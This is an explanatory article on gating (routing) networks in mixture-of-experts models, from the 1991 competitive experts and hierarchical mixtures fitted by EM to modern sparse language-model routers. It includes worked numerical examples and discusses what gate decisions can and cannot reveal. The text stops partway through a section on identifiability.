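# Gating networks in mixtures of experts, from 1991 to today, and what their decisions reveal

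## What a gate does in a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts is a neural network, or one layer of a network, that contains several smaller networks side by side, called experts. A function called the gate sets how much each expert counts for each input. People who work on language models usually call the gate a router. The design dates from 1991, and some of the largest language models with public weights now use it, with hundreds of experts in a single layer.

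The experts in a layer usually share one shape and start from random numbers, and any differences between them arise in training. Nobody assigns an expert a subject such as law or chemistry, though the name suggests it. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, an introduction from the Vector Institute in Toronto, warn against picturing a ready-made "code expert" or "reasoning expert". It is therefore an open question whether a gate's choices follow any pattern that a person could describe, and answering it requires examining those choices.

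### Scores, weights and the weighted sum

The gate takes in a vector x, which is a list of numbers that represents the input. From it the gate computes one raw number per expert, the gate score (many papers call it a routing logit). In the simplest common form the gate holds, for each expert i, a vector βᵢ as long as x and a constant αᵢ. It multiplies βᵢ and x entry by entry, sums the products and adds the constant:

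sᵢ = βᵢ · x + αᵢ

The score is high when x points in roughly the same direction as βᵢ. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how linear scores divide the input space into regions with flat boundaries, with a different expert scoring highest in each region. With quadratic scores, the boundaries can be curved.

Raw scores can be negative and have no natural scale, so the gate turns them into weights. The usual tool is the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

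gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights are all positive and add up to one. Each expert meanwhile computes its own output Eᵢ(x), and the output of the whole mixture is the weighted sum

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

If four experts, A to D, have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the exponentials of those scores are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 11.48, gives weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Adding ten to all four scores would not change these weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A score of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other experts' scores.

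If all four experts run, the mixture is dense. In a sparse mixture only a few experts run on each input, most often under top-k gating, which keeps the k highest scores and skips the other experts. With k = 2 in the example, only A and B run. Their weights, 0.64 and 0.24, add up to 0.88. Many models rescale them to add up to one, which gives 0.73 and 0.27, while others leave them unchanged. ElKady and colleagues explain the case for rescaling. When the gate spreads its weight over many experts, the few that run hold little of it, and the layer's output shrinks only because the rest of the weight went to experts that did not run. With 128 experts and equal scores, the top two would hold less than 2 percent of the weight between them.

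Top-k gating also means that a small change in scores can change the output abruptly. Suppose C's score rises from 0.99 to 1.01, just past B's score of 1. In a dense mixture, C's weight changes by about a third of a percentage point, and the output barely changes. Under top-2 gating, C replaces B and takes over its weight of roughly 0.27. A list of the chosen experts doesn't show how close the choice was.

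Many gates use softmax, but others use different functions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a gate that applies the square root of the softplus function, log(1 + eˢ), to each score. The previous generation used a sigmoid. Both functions treat each expert's score separately, whereas with softmax, raising one expert's score lowers every other expert's weight.

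Developers train the gate together with the experts. The gate can collapse, sending nearly all inputs to a few experts, so developers add load balancing, a set of rules that keeps the experts' workloads about equal.

### Where the gate sits in a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector called its hidden state. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a stack of layers revises these vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from other tokens into the hidden state of the current one. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the vector back to its original size. Each part adds its result to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, which is called a residual connection.

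In a mixture-of-experts transformer, a gate and a set of expert networks replace the single feed-forward network, while attention stays the same (*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, 2026). The experts are themselves feed-forward networks, typically smaller than the one they replace (*Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, 2025).

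The gate's input is a hidden state to which attention has already added context, so the same word can go to different experts in different sentences. The gate routes each token separately, so neighbouring words can also go to different experts. Each mixture layer has its own gate and its own experts, so expert 5 in the tenth layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the eleventh.

A model's gates make many decisions for each token. OLMoE, a small open model, has 16 layers, and the gate in each layer picks 8 of 64 experts, for a total of 128 picks per token, according to *SLEM* (2026). At any one layer, the gate can choose among about 4.4 billion different sets of eight. Some models also keep a few ordinary, dense layers. LFM2-8B-A1B, which *SLEM* also describes, begins with two dense layers and has mixtures in the remaining 22.

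Many recent models add shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the gate's choices. He and colleagues write such a layer as a sum over the shared experts plus a sum over the routed experts, with gate weights only in the second. Their analysis suggests that the shared experts can capture structure common to all inputs and leave local differences to the routed experts. Because the shared experts always run, a list of the gate's choices does not include every expert that processed a token.

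### Total and active parameters

Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training. In a sparse mixture, the total parameter count can be far larger than the active count, which is the number of parameters used to process one token.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate how many of the model's parameters are used for each token. The model has 23 mixture layers, each with 128 routed experts and one shared expert. A routed expert consists mainly of two matrices of 2,688 by 1,856 numbers, or 9,977,856 parameters in total. The shared expert is twice as wide and has 19,955,712. Over all 23 layers, the experts hold about 29.8 billion parameters, but each token uses only six routed experts and the shared expert per layer, which hold about 1.84 billion. With attention, embeddings and the other parts, the model has 31.75 billion parameters in total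 and 3.31 billion active. The active count excludes the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Including them raises it to 3.75 billion.

By the same figures, a linear gate for one of these layers needs 128 vectors of 2,688 numbers, or about 344,000 parameters, while the layer's experts hold 1.3 billion. The experts that the gates select for a token account for only about 1.38 billion of the 3.31 billion active parameters, or 42 percent. The rest are used regardless of which experts the gates select.

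The gap is wider in the largest models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4*, activates about 3 percent of its parameters for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives figures that work out to just under 4 percent. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, one of them dense.

| Model | Mixture layers | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Total parameters | Active parameters |
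|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 | 6.9 billion | about 1.3 billion |
| Sovereign Indic-first model | 23 | 128 | 6 | 31.75 billion | 3.31 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 384 | 6 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 896 | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

Using only some of the experts for each token saves computation but not memory. As *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out, all the parameters must stay in memory because any expert may be needed for the next token.

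### Three questions about one decision

Someone who wants to "read" a gate may be asking any of three things:

- Which experts ran?
- Why did the gate choose them?
- What did they contribute to the output?

If an engineer logs one gate while a model processes a contract, the log might list experts A and B for a certain comma, with weights 0.73 and 0.27. The engineer then knows, without having to interpret anything, that A and B were the only routed experts at that layer that ran for that comma.

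A log entry showing that the gate sent a comma to expert A does not explain why. A's score may rise at any comma, in legal prose, or after a number. A may also have a large constant αᵢ, so that the gate picks it for almost every input and the comma had little effect. Any of these would produce the same log entry. Further logging can rule some of them out. For example, if A also runs on commas in recipes, legal prose looks like a poor explanation. But punctuation, topic and position tend to occur together in real text, so counts alone may never separate their effects.

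The gate is a short formula, and anyone with the model's weights can calculate that A scored higher than C because (β_A − β_C) · x + (α_A − α_C) was positive. This explanation is correct but unhelpful. It gives the reason as a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the engineer wanted to know what that direction represents in the text.

An expert's contribution depends as much on the size of its output as on its gate weight. Suppose outputs have just two entries, and for this comma A returns (0.1, 0) while B returns (0, 2). The weighted sum is about (0.07, 0.54), so B supplies nearly all of the output despite its smaller weight. Experts can also cancel each other. If A returned (1, 0) and B returned (−2.7, 0), the layer would add almost nothing to the hidden state, even though both experts ran in full. Later layers may also amplify or undo what an expert added. "Contribution"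 can therefore mean either the vector an expert adds at this layer or the change it makes to the word the model finally predicts, and the two can differ.

Knowing exactly why an expert was selected doesn't reveal what it contributed either. In the first three mixture layers of the models in *DeepSeek-V4*, a fixed hash function picks the experts from the token's vocabulary ID alone, regardless of context. The ID fully explains why a given expert ran on a given token, but not what the expert did with it. Conversely, a researcher might establish that an expert reliably makes a closing bracket more likely without knowing what in the hidden state leads the gate to select it.

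### Four terms from interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and research on gates borrows much of its vocabulary.

A neuron or expert is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as commas in contracts and German verbs, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Polysemanticity makes any one-line label for an expert suspect, because the label may fit only the examples that someone looked at.

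Superposition is a proposed cause of this. A network may store more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list it among the field's core hypotheses, which is the safer description. If it holds for hidden states, a gate's input is a combination of overlapping features, and several of them may raise a score together.

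Ablation means removing or silencing part of a model to see what changes. It tests whether the part matters to a behaviour, which observation alone cannot do. With a sparse gate, the conclusion about an expert can depend on whether researchers remove it before or after the gate chooses. In the worked example, if a researcher silences A after the gate has chosen, only B contributes, and its weight stays at 0.27. If the researcher bars A before the gate chooses, C becomes the second choice and B's weight rises to 0.73.

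The logit lens converts an intermediate vector into the words it would make the model predict by applying the model's final output step early. The vector an expert adds has as many dimensions as the hidden state, so in principle the lens works on it too. The lens shows only the part of a vector that directly affects the prediction of the next word, and in early layers it often produces nonsense.

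## The first gates, in which experts competed for each case

The 1991 gate was a remedy for interference, in which training a neural network on one sub-task damages what it has learned about another. This can happen because a single network stores everything it learns in one set of parameters. French's *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes an experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a network 17 addition facts, the sums of 1 with each number from 1 to 9 in either order. The network forgot these sums abruptly once it had to learn something new, whereas people who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first fairly gradually.

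A designer who knows the sub-tasks beforehand can give each its own network and let a gate switch between them. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) describes a system meant to learn the division itself. The experts all receive the same input, and the gate, a small network with softmax outputs, usually receives it too. When the system gets a case wrong, training should mainly correct the experts to which the gate gave the most weight. Whether it does depends on the error function, the quantity that training reduces.

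### Three error functions

Suppose a case has a desired output d. Expert i has output oᵢ and gate weight pᵢ, and E now stands for the error. In a simple example, d is 1, two experts output 0.8 and 0, and the gate gives each a weight of 0.5.

The obvious choice is to compare the target with the blended output:

E = ‖d − Σᵢ pᵢoᵢ‖²

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so for single numbers this is the squared difference. The blend here is 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. Training raises both outputs equally, and if the gate weights stay at 0.5, the error reaches zero when the experts output 1.4 and 0.6. The first expert started out nearly right but ends up further from the target, and neither expert is right without the other. Hinton makes the same objection in his lecture slides *Mixtures of Experts*, with a drawing of a predictor that has to move away from the target to make up for the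 average of the others.

Blending the experts' outputs also ties the experts together during training, because a change in one changes the remaining error that the others must correct. According to Jacobs and colleagues, such systems tend to use many experts for each case, which defeats the purpose of having separate experts.

Their second function gives each expert an error of its own and adds these up, weighted by the gate:

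E = Σᵢ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²

This is the average error of a system in which the gate picks one expert at random, choosing expert i with probability pᵢ. Each expert now has to produce the whole answer, and the other experts' outputs cannot reverse the direction of its correction. Training also raises the gate's score for any expert whose error is below the weighted average. In the example, the average is 0.52 and the first expert's error is 0.04, so the gate shifts towards that expert.

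The weakness is in how the experts learn. The derivative of E with respect to oᵢ is −2pᵢ(d − oᵢ), and training moves each output in the opposite direction, in proportion to the derivative's size. That size is 0.2 for the first expert and 1 for the second. When the gate weights are equal, the expert that fits worst always learns fastest, even as the gate lowers its weight for that case.

The third function is the one that Jacobs and colleagues used in their experiments, because it performed better:

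E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

To find its gradient, write fᵢ for exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²), which is 1 for a perfect answer and falls towards 0 as the answer gets worse. Write S for the sum Σⱼ pⱼfⱼ, so that E = −log S. The derivative of −log S is −1/S times the derivative of S. Only one term of S contains oᵢ, and the derivative of that term is pᵢfᵢ(d − oᵢ). Therefore

∂E/∂oᵢ = −hᵢ(d − oᵢ), where hᵢ = pᵢfᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼfⱼ

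The number hᵢ is the expert's share of responsibility for the case, or in statistical terms, a posterior probability. The shares add up to one. Each share depends on the expert's gate weight and on how well the expert did compared with the others.

The gate's gradient follows in the same way. Raising the score sᵢ slightly increases pᵢ and takes weight from every expert in proportion, so the derivative of S is pᵢ(fᵢ − S). Multiplying by −1/S gives

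∂E/∂sᵢ = pᵢ − hᵢ

An expert's score rises when its share exceeds its current gate weight and falls when the share is smaller. *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, a companion paper by Jacobs and Jordan, describes this as the gate's weights moving towards the shares.

In the example, f₁ = exp(−0.02) ≈ 0.98 and f₂ = exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. The gate weights are equal and cancel out, so the first expert's share is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.61), or about 0.62, and the second's is about 0.38. Training therefore moves the first expert's gate weight from 0.5 towards 0.62. If training could adjust the two scores directly, one step with a step size of one would raise that weight to about 0.56.

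The second expert still gets the larger correction here, but it is now about three times as large (0.38 × 1 against 0.62 × 0.2) instead of five. With equal gate weights, the correction to an expert at distance r from the target is proportional to r · exp(−½r²), which grows until r reaches 1 and then shrinks. The best-fitting expert therefore learns fastest when every expert is more than 1 away from the target, the case Jacobs and colleagues describe. Outputs of −1 and −2 meet this condition, so the better-fitting expert gets the larger correction there.

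| Error function | Pull on each expert, outputs 0.8 and 0 | Pull on each expert, outputs −1 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the blend | 0.6 and 0.6 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Weighted sum of errors | 0.2 and 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Minus log of the sum | 0.12 and 0.38 | 1.85 and 0.23 |

Even the third function would not produce specialists if there were only one case to learn. Both experts would eventually output 1, so it would not matter which one the gate favored. Experts specialize when no single expert can fit all the cases.

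### Four vowels, and two or three experts in use

Jacobs and colleagues tested their design on recordings that Peterson and Barney had published in 1952, in which 75 men, women and children read words such as "heed" and "hid". The system had to distinguish [i] from [I], the vowels in those two words, and both from a second pair, [a] and [A]. The vowels within each pair overlap. The system's only inputs were each vowel's first and second formants, which are resonant frequencies of the speaker's vocal tract.

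The mixtures had four or eight experts, each able to draw only one straight line across the plane of the two formants. For comparison, the researchers trained single networks with one hidden layer of 6 or 12 units, which had roughly as many parameters as the mixtures. They trained every system on the first 50 speakers until its average squared error fell to 0.08, then tested it on the other 25 speakers. They ran each system 25 times.

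| System | Correct, training speakers | Correct, test speakers | Average epochs (passes through the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,124 |
| 8 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,083 |
| Single network, 6 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,209 |
| Single network, 12 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,435 |

The mixtures learned in about half as many passes but were no more accurate. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the identical scores to the data, in which small shifts in the decision boundaries do not change which examples a system gets wrong. On this task, the result therefore supports only a claim about learning speed.

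Even the speed may depend on the set-up. In cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, an informal and undated re-run on the same two formants, the mixture learned more slowly than a single network of equal size. Over five runs, the mixture of four experts needed about 22 epochs to reach 90 percent accuracy on test speakers, while the single network needed about 12. The mixture finished slightly ahead, at 92.8 percent against 90.1. The re-run updated its parameters after small batches of examples, whereas the original made one update per pass. It also used a different stopping rule and a version of the error function for classification. The re-run doesn't refute the 1991 timings, but it gives reason to doubt that the halving is a general property of mixtures.

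In every 1991 run with four or eight experts, the gate eventually used only two or three and gave the others a weight of practically zero on every case. The gate in the re-run likewise kept two of four. This would count as collapse in a large model, but it did no harm here because two or three straight lines were enough for the problem.

These mixtures were dense, so every expert ran on every case, even when its gate weight was near zero. But each expert's outputs were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so an expert with a weight near zero contributed almost nothing to the result.

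For one four-expert run, Jacobs and colleagues plotted the vowels on the formant plane and drew the decision lines of the experts and the gate. Expert 1 separated [i] from [I]. Experts 0 and 2 both separated [a] from [A], whose ideal boundary is slightly curved. The gate's line crossed that boundary, and the gate gave more weight to expert 2 on the left of its line and to expert 0 on the right. Together, the two experts' straight lines approximated the curve.

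The plot shows that the gate gave expert 2 more weight when a recording's formants fell to the left of the line, but that line does not separate any two vowels. Experts 0 and 2 had the same sub-task, and the gate divided it between them because one straight line could not follow a curve. So even in this small system, it would be wrong to say that each expert had its own sub-task.

A second plot, from a run with eight experts, tracked the experts' decision lines during training. The gate began with equal weights, so every expert received errors from all four vowels, and all the lines moved toward the same compromise. Then some experts began to receive slightly more error from one pair of vowels than from the other, and their lines separated. Expert 5 settled on [i] and [I]. Experts 4 and 6 both approached the best single line for [a] and [A], then split to follow the curve of the boundary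 between those vowels. The numbering is arbitrary, since all eight experts had the same form. In the re-run, the random starting values determined which two experts remained in use.

### Dividing the work by task or by speaker

In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) used ten vowels from the same recordings and varied the gate's input. When the gate received only the formants, it divided the cases by tongue position. It always sent the four front vowels to one expert but sent the back vowels to several, not always in the same way.

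In another version, the experts received the formants and the gate received only the speaker's identity. The gate then grouped speakers roughly into men, women and children without being given those categories. In one typical run with ten experts, the gate ranked expert 5 first for 84 percent of the men and expert 9 first for 87 percent of the children. Converted from percentages to numbers of speakers, expert 5 served 27 men and 5 women, and expert 9 served 13 children and 8 women. Calling expert 9 the children's expert would therefore be wrong for more than a third of the speakers it served.

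The mixtures made fewer errors than single networks on this harder task. On speakers outside the training set, the mixture that used formants alone got 15.1 percent of cases wrong, against 23.3 percent for a single network. The mixtures' larger size might explain the difference. In the version whose gate saw each speaker's range of formants, the mixture started with almost 3,600 parameters, while the single network had about 1,200. Nowlan and Hinton reply that idle experts often cut the mixture's effective number of parameters by more than half. They had also tried single networks of different sizes and chosen the smallest that performed close to the best, so extra hidden units would probably not have closed the gap.

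In other early experiments, the gate received a label naming the task. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, devised two vision tasks to study why the primate brain uses different pathways to identify and locate objects. One of nine objects appears at one of nine places on a simulated retina, and the task is to identify either the object or its place. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto gave the tasks to an early system of gated experts, and Jacobs and Jordan repeated the experiment with the competitive error function. The three experts, which had 36, 18 and no hidden units, received both the image and the label, while the gate received only the label.

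In every simulation, one of the two larger experts took over the "what" task and the expert without hidden units took over the "where" task. This division suits their abilities, because a network without hidden units can work out an object's location in these images but cannot identify the object as easily. *Discovering Structure-Function Relationships in a Competitive Modular Connectionist Architecture* also reports that experts tend to win the tasks that fit their structure.

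The gate in this experiment is fully interpretable, but it had very little to learn. Its input had only two possible values, so a table with two rows describes everything it learned. The designers had already divided the work into tasks, and competition settled only which expert got which task. The split is also not good evidence that vision needs two systems, because the error function was designed to reward splitting.

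In Jacobs and Jordan's second experiment, the gate had more to learn. A simulated robot arm had to follow a set path while carrying various payloads, and the gate received each payload's identity but not its mass. The system had six experts and assigned light, medium and heavy payloads to different experts. It learned much faster than a single network.

In *The Meta-Pi Network* (1990), on speech recognition, Hampshire and Waibel instead controlled what each expert was trained on. They first trained six modules, each on the speech of one Japanese announcer, to distinguish the consonants b, d and g. They then trained a gate to combine the modules, using only the error of the final answer and no labels for who was speaking. The system recognized 98.4 percent of the consonants, against 95.9 percent for a single network trained on all six speakers.

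That comparison is lopsided. Hampshire and Waibel report in *Connectionist Architectures for Multi-Speaker Phoneme Recognition* that the Meta-Pi network had 144,000 connections and the single network had 6,233. For a fairer comparison, they also trained the gate of a system the same size as Meta-Pi to identify the speaker. That system scored 98.3 percent, so knowing the speaker's identity gave no advantage over learning a useful blend.

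The gate singled out one module in fewer than 30 percent of utterances. Usually it combined several, often modules for speakers of the same sex. This fits what Jacobs and colleagues say about the error of a blend, which Hampshire and Waibel used. However, these modules had already learned their own speakers separately, so they had not grown dependent on each other.

One announcer, whom the paper calls MHT, had his own module, but the trained gate never used it for any speaker. The system still recognized his speech with 99.8 percent accuracy by blending other men's modules. Hampshire and Waibel attribute this to MHT's module doing well on his speech but badly on the other five speakers', and to the other male modules already covering him. Knowing what each module had learned would not have justified assuming that the gate would send MHT's speech to his own module.

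### Why these gates could be read by eye

Researchers could interpret the early gates because few experts remained in use, the inputs were raw measurements or labels, and they knew the sub-tasks well enough to recognize a sensible division. In the vowel experiment, the gate's boundaries were also straight, so a plot with two or three lines showed which expert the gate favored for any input.

Straight boundaries mattered least, because a gate with two inputs can be drawn as a map, with each region coloured by the expert the gate weights most heavily, even when the boundaries are curved. Nowlan and Hinton's formant gate, for example, had two inputs and ten hidden units, which allow curved boundaries. Additional inputs make a gate harder to draw, since each one needs its own axis, and a gate that takes in a full sound spectrum would need an axis for every frequency band at every moment it covers.

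The Meta-Pi gate was a network with hidden layers, and its input was a series of spectra with 16 numbers each, so Hampshire and Waibel could not draw its boundaries. Instead, they inspected the connections from its input to its first hidden layer. The positive and negative connections formed regular blocks that tended to line up with the speakers' formants. They concluded that the gate recognized male speech by energy at low frequencies and by the distance between the second and third formants, and female speech by a high third formant.

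This is a plausible explanation of the gate's choices. It was possible because each input number measured the energy in a known band of frequencies, so a block of connections could be matched with something in the speaker's voice. But it rests on inspection alone. The paper includes no experiment that removes the low-frequency energy from a man's speech to see whether the gate then switches to the women's modules.

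## Hierarchies of gates and their reading as probabilities

Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities. Jordan and Jacobs (1993) built a full statistical model on this idea in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, an MIT memo whose journal version appeared in 1994. The model gives a gate's weights an exact meaning, though the same mathematics shows that some of the numbers inside a gate mean very little on their own.

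### A tree of soft splits

Jordan and Jacobs started from decision trees. CART, a method from 1984, divides the data into regions with yes-or-no questions and fits a simple model, such as a constant, in each region. Such methods train quickly, but their estimates are unstable because each one uses only the data from its own region. Jordan and Jacobs softened the splits so that a case can lie partly in several regions and contribute to the estimates in all of them.

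Their model is a tree with a gate at every fork and an expert at the end of every branch. With two levels, the top gate gives branch i a weight gᵢ, and the gate on that branch gives its expert j a weight gⱼ|ᵢ. Every gate receives the same input x and applies softmax to linear scores. If expert j on branch i outputs oᵢⱼ, the tree's output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Σⱼ gⱼ|ᵢ oᵢⱼ

An expert's overall weight is the product of the weights along its path. Suppose the top gate gives 0.6 to the left branch and 0.4 to the right. The left gate splits its share evenly, and the right gate splits its share 0.9 to 0.1. The four experts then have weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.04. The third expert has the largest weight even though it is on the right branch, so someone who follows the larger weight at each gate will miss it.

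With two branches, and with the constants folded into the vectors, the gate's formula reduces to

g₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁ − β₂) · x))

The direction of the vector β₁ − β₂ sets the angle of the boundary, and the vector's length sets how sharp the boundary is. A long vector gives an almost yes-or-no split. If the vector is zero, both branches get 0.5 everywhere.

To turn this into a probability model, Jordan and Jacobs assume that each answer arises in stages. Chance picks a branch with probability gᵢ, then an expert on that branch with probability gⱼ|ᵢ, and that expert generates the answer, for example as its own output plus Gaussian noise. If Pᵢⱼ(d) is the probability density that an expert gives to the right answer d, the whole tree gives it

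P(d | x) = Σᵢ gᵢ Σⱼ gⱼ|ᵢ Pᵢⱼ(d)

The likelihood is the product of these values over all training cases, and fitting the model means finding parameters that make it large. With a single gate and a noise variance of one, this is the same as minimizing the third error function of 1991.

Jordan and Jacobs's model assumes that an expert is picked at random. They tested it on a robot arm, which follows equations of motion and has no mechanism that selects an expert at random. A gate weight of 0.7 is a probability within the model, and how well it describes the world depends on how well the model fits.

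### Fitting the tree by EM

If somebody had recorded which expert generated each case, fitting would be easy. Each expert would learn from its own cases, and the gates would learn to predict the recorded labels. Nobody has those labels, so Jordan and Jacobs used expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for problems with missing data that Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977. It fills in the labels with probabilities and then improves them, round by round:

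1. For every case, compute each expert's responsibility, hᵢⱼ = gᵢ gⱼ|ᵢ Pᵢⱼ(d) / P(d | x), using the current parameters.
2. Refit each expert to all the cases, counting each case in proportion to that expert's responsibility for it.
3. Refit the top gate so that its weights come as close as they can to the branches' total responsibilities.
4. Refit each lower gate in the same way, counting each case in proportion to its branch's responsibility.
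5. Start again with the new parameters.

Suppose an expert can output only a constant, and its responsibilities for three cases with answers 1, 2 and 9 are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Its new output is the weighted average of the answers, (0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 9) / 1.8, or about 1.9. The third case has little weight because another expert has most of the responsibility for it.

EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but in practice it settles at a local maximum, which may not be the best fit. In *Hierarchies of adaptive experts* (1991), Jordan and Jacobs had trained an earlier version of the tree by gradient ascent, which takes small steps whose size the user has to choose. EM instead solves each refitting problem outright. A linear expert needs one weighted regression, but a softmax gate needs an inner loop of repeated regressions. To avoid the loop, Jordan and Jacobs also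 tried fitting the gate's scores to the logarithms of the responsibilities by ordinary least squares, which only approximates the maximum-likelihood fit. *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts* (Xu, Jordan and Hinton, 1994) instead changed the mathematical form of the gate and reported faster convergence in simulations.

### The robot arm

The test problem was a simulated arm with four joints. The model had to predict the joints' four accelerations from their positions, velocities and torques, twelve numbers in all. Jordan and Jacobs generated 15,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases. Their tree had four levels of two-way gates, 15 in total, and 16 linear experts. They compared it with a network of 60 hidden units, which had about as many parameters and learned by backpropagation, the usual gradient method. They also ran CART and MARS, a method that fits simple surfaces over rectangular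 regions. Relative error is the squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average.

| Method | Relative error | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear fit | 0.31 | 1 |
| CART, splits parallel to the axes | 0.17 | – |
| MARS | 0.16 | – |
| CART, splits at any angle | 0.13 | – |
| Tree of gates, EM with the least-squares shortcut | 0.12 | 39 |
| Tree of gates, full EM | 0.10 | 35 |
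| Backpropagation network | 0.09 | 5,500 |

The network's figures are averages over only five of its ten runs, because the other five never reached a reasonable error. All the tree's runs did. Jordan and Jacobs advise caution about the differences in accuracy, partly because a gate high in the tree can "pinch off" a branch and make the parameters below it useless, so equal parameter counts do not guarantee equal capacity. They also stopped training where the error on the test cases was lowest and reported that error, which makes both the tree and the network look slightly more accurate than they are.

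They consider the difference in speed more definite, at more than a hundredfold. But one pass of EM takes more computation than one pass of backpropagation, because it solves a regression for every expert and gate. The network was also at its slowest in this comparison, since it updated its parameters only once per pass. When it updated after every case, it needed 63 passes and reached an error of 0.08. An EM-style tree that also updated after every case needed two passes and reached 0.12. The same tree trained by gradient steps took 104 passes and reached only 0.15, worse than the network on both counts, so the speed came from the fitting procedure and the gates alone gave no advantage.

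### Before and after the right answer

The gate weight and the responsibility are both probabilities of an expert and are easy to confuse. The gate weight, which Jordan and Jacobs call the prior probability, depends only on the input. The responsibility, or posterior probability, also depends on the right answer.

Suppose a gate gives expert 1 a weight of 0.7 and expert 2 a weight of 0.3. The experts output 2 and 5, the noise has a variance of one, and the right answer is 4.5. Up to a common factor, the experts' densities at 4.5 are exp(−½ × 2.5²) ≈ 0.044 and exp(−½ × 0.5²) ≈ 0.88. Multiplying by the gate weights gives 0.031 and 0.265. Dividing each by their sum gives responsibilities of about 0.10 and 0.90, so expert 2 gets most of the responsibility even though the gate gave expert 1 the larger weight.

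When someone uses the model, only the first pair of numbers exists. The mixture predicts 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9, and a log would contain 0.7 and 0.3. We can say only in hindsight that expert 2 was the right one for this case, so that can't explain the gate's choice.

The two kinds of probability agree on average over the training cases when the likelihood is at a maximum, though they can differ in any single case. Each gate has a constant term, and if the differences between responsibility and gate weight did not add up to zero, changing that term would increase the likelihood. So if an expert's average gate weight is 0.3, its average responsibility is also 0.3.

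Plots of a fitted model can blur the distinction between gate weights and responsibilities. For each fork of their tree, Jordan and Jacobs drew a histogram of the responsibilities over the training cases. Before training, most were near 0.5. By the end, most were near 0 or 1, with the upper forks separating first, and Jordan and Jacobs took this as a sign that the gates were forming sharper splits. That is plausible, but responsibilities can be extreme even if the gate is useless. If the gate in the example gave 0.5 to each expert for every input, a right answer of 2 would still make expert 1's responsibility about 0.99. A histogram of the gate weights would be better evidence.

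Even when the output is known, a fitted mixture doesn't always identify which expert generated a case. Chamroukhi and Huynh (2018), in *Regularized Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Feature Selection in Mixtures-of-Experts Models*, generated 100 artificial data sets from a known mixture of two experts. They fitted mixtures to the data and assigned each case to the expert with the higher responsibility, which is computed from both the input and the output. The standard fit identified the true source of about 90 percent of cases. The gate alone has less information because it uses only the input.

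### What the data leave undetermined

Since softmax depends only on the differences between scores, adding the same vector to every expert's βᵢ, or the same number to every αᵢ, doesn't change the weights the gate assigns. For example, if three experts have coefficients of 2, 1 and −1 for some input variable, subtracting 2 from each gives 0, −1 and −3 without changing the gate's behavior. The sign of the second expert's coefficient is therefore arbitrary and can't support a claim such as "this input counts in favor of expert 2".

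The usual solution is to choose one expert as a reference and fix its coefficients at zero. With the third expert as reference, the coefficients become 3, 2 and 0. The 2 now means that when the input rises by one, the ratio of expert 2's weight to expert 3's is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. Expert 2's weight itself may still fall. If this is the gate's only input and the constants are zero, expert 2's weight is about 0.02 at an input of −2, 0.33 at 0 and 0.12 at 2. The weight rises at first as expert 2 gains on expert 3, then falls as expert 1 overtakes both.

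As in the vowel experiments, the experts' numbering is arbitrary, so "expert 2" in one fit may not correspond to "expert 2" in another. Chamroukhi and Huynh therefore had to put the experts in a common order before comparing their fits with the truth.

A subtler problem is that gate and expert parameters can have similar effects. In *A General Theory for Softmax Gating Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts*, Nguyen, Akbarian and colleagues (2024) studied mixtures whose experts are simple classifiers. They assume that the data come from such a mixture and that the fitted model has more experts than the true one. The problem arises when one of the true experts gives the same class probabilities for every input. A small change in that expert's gate vector then has the same effect on its term in the mixture, up to a constant factor, as a small change in the expert's own coefficients, so the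 two are hard to distinguish from the data.

Nguyen and colleagues measure the damage by how fast errors shrink as the number of cases, n, grows. The figures below omit logarithmic corrections to the first two rates.

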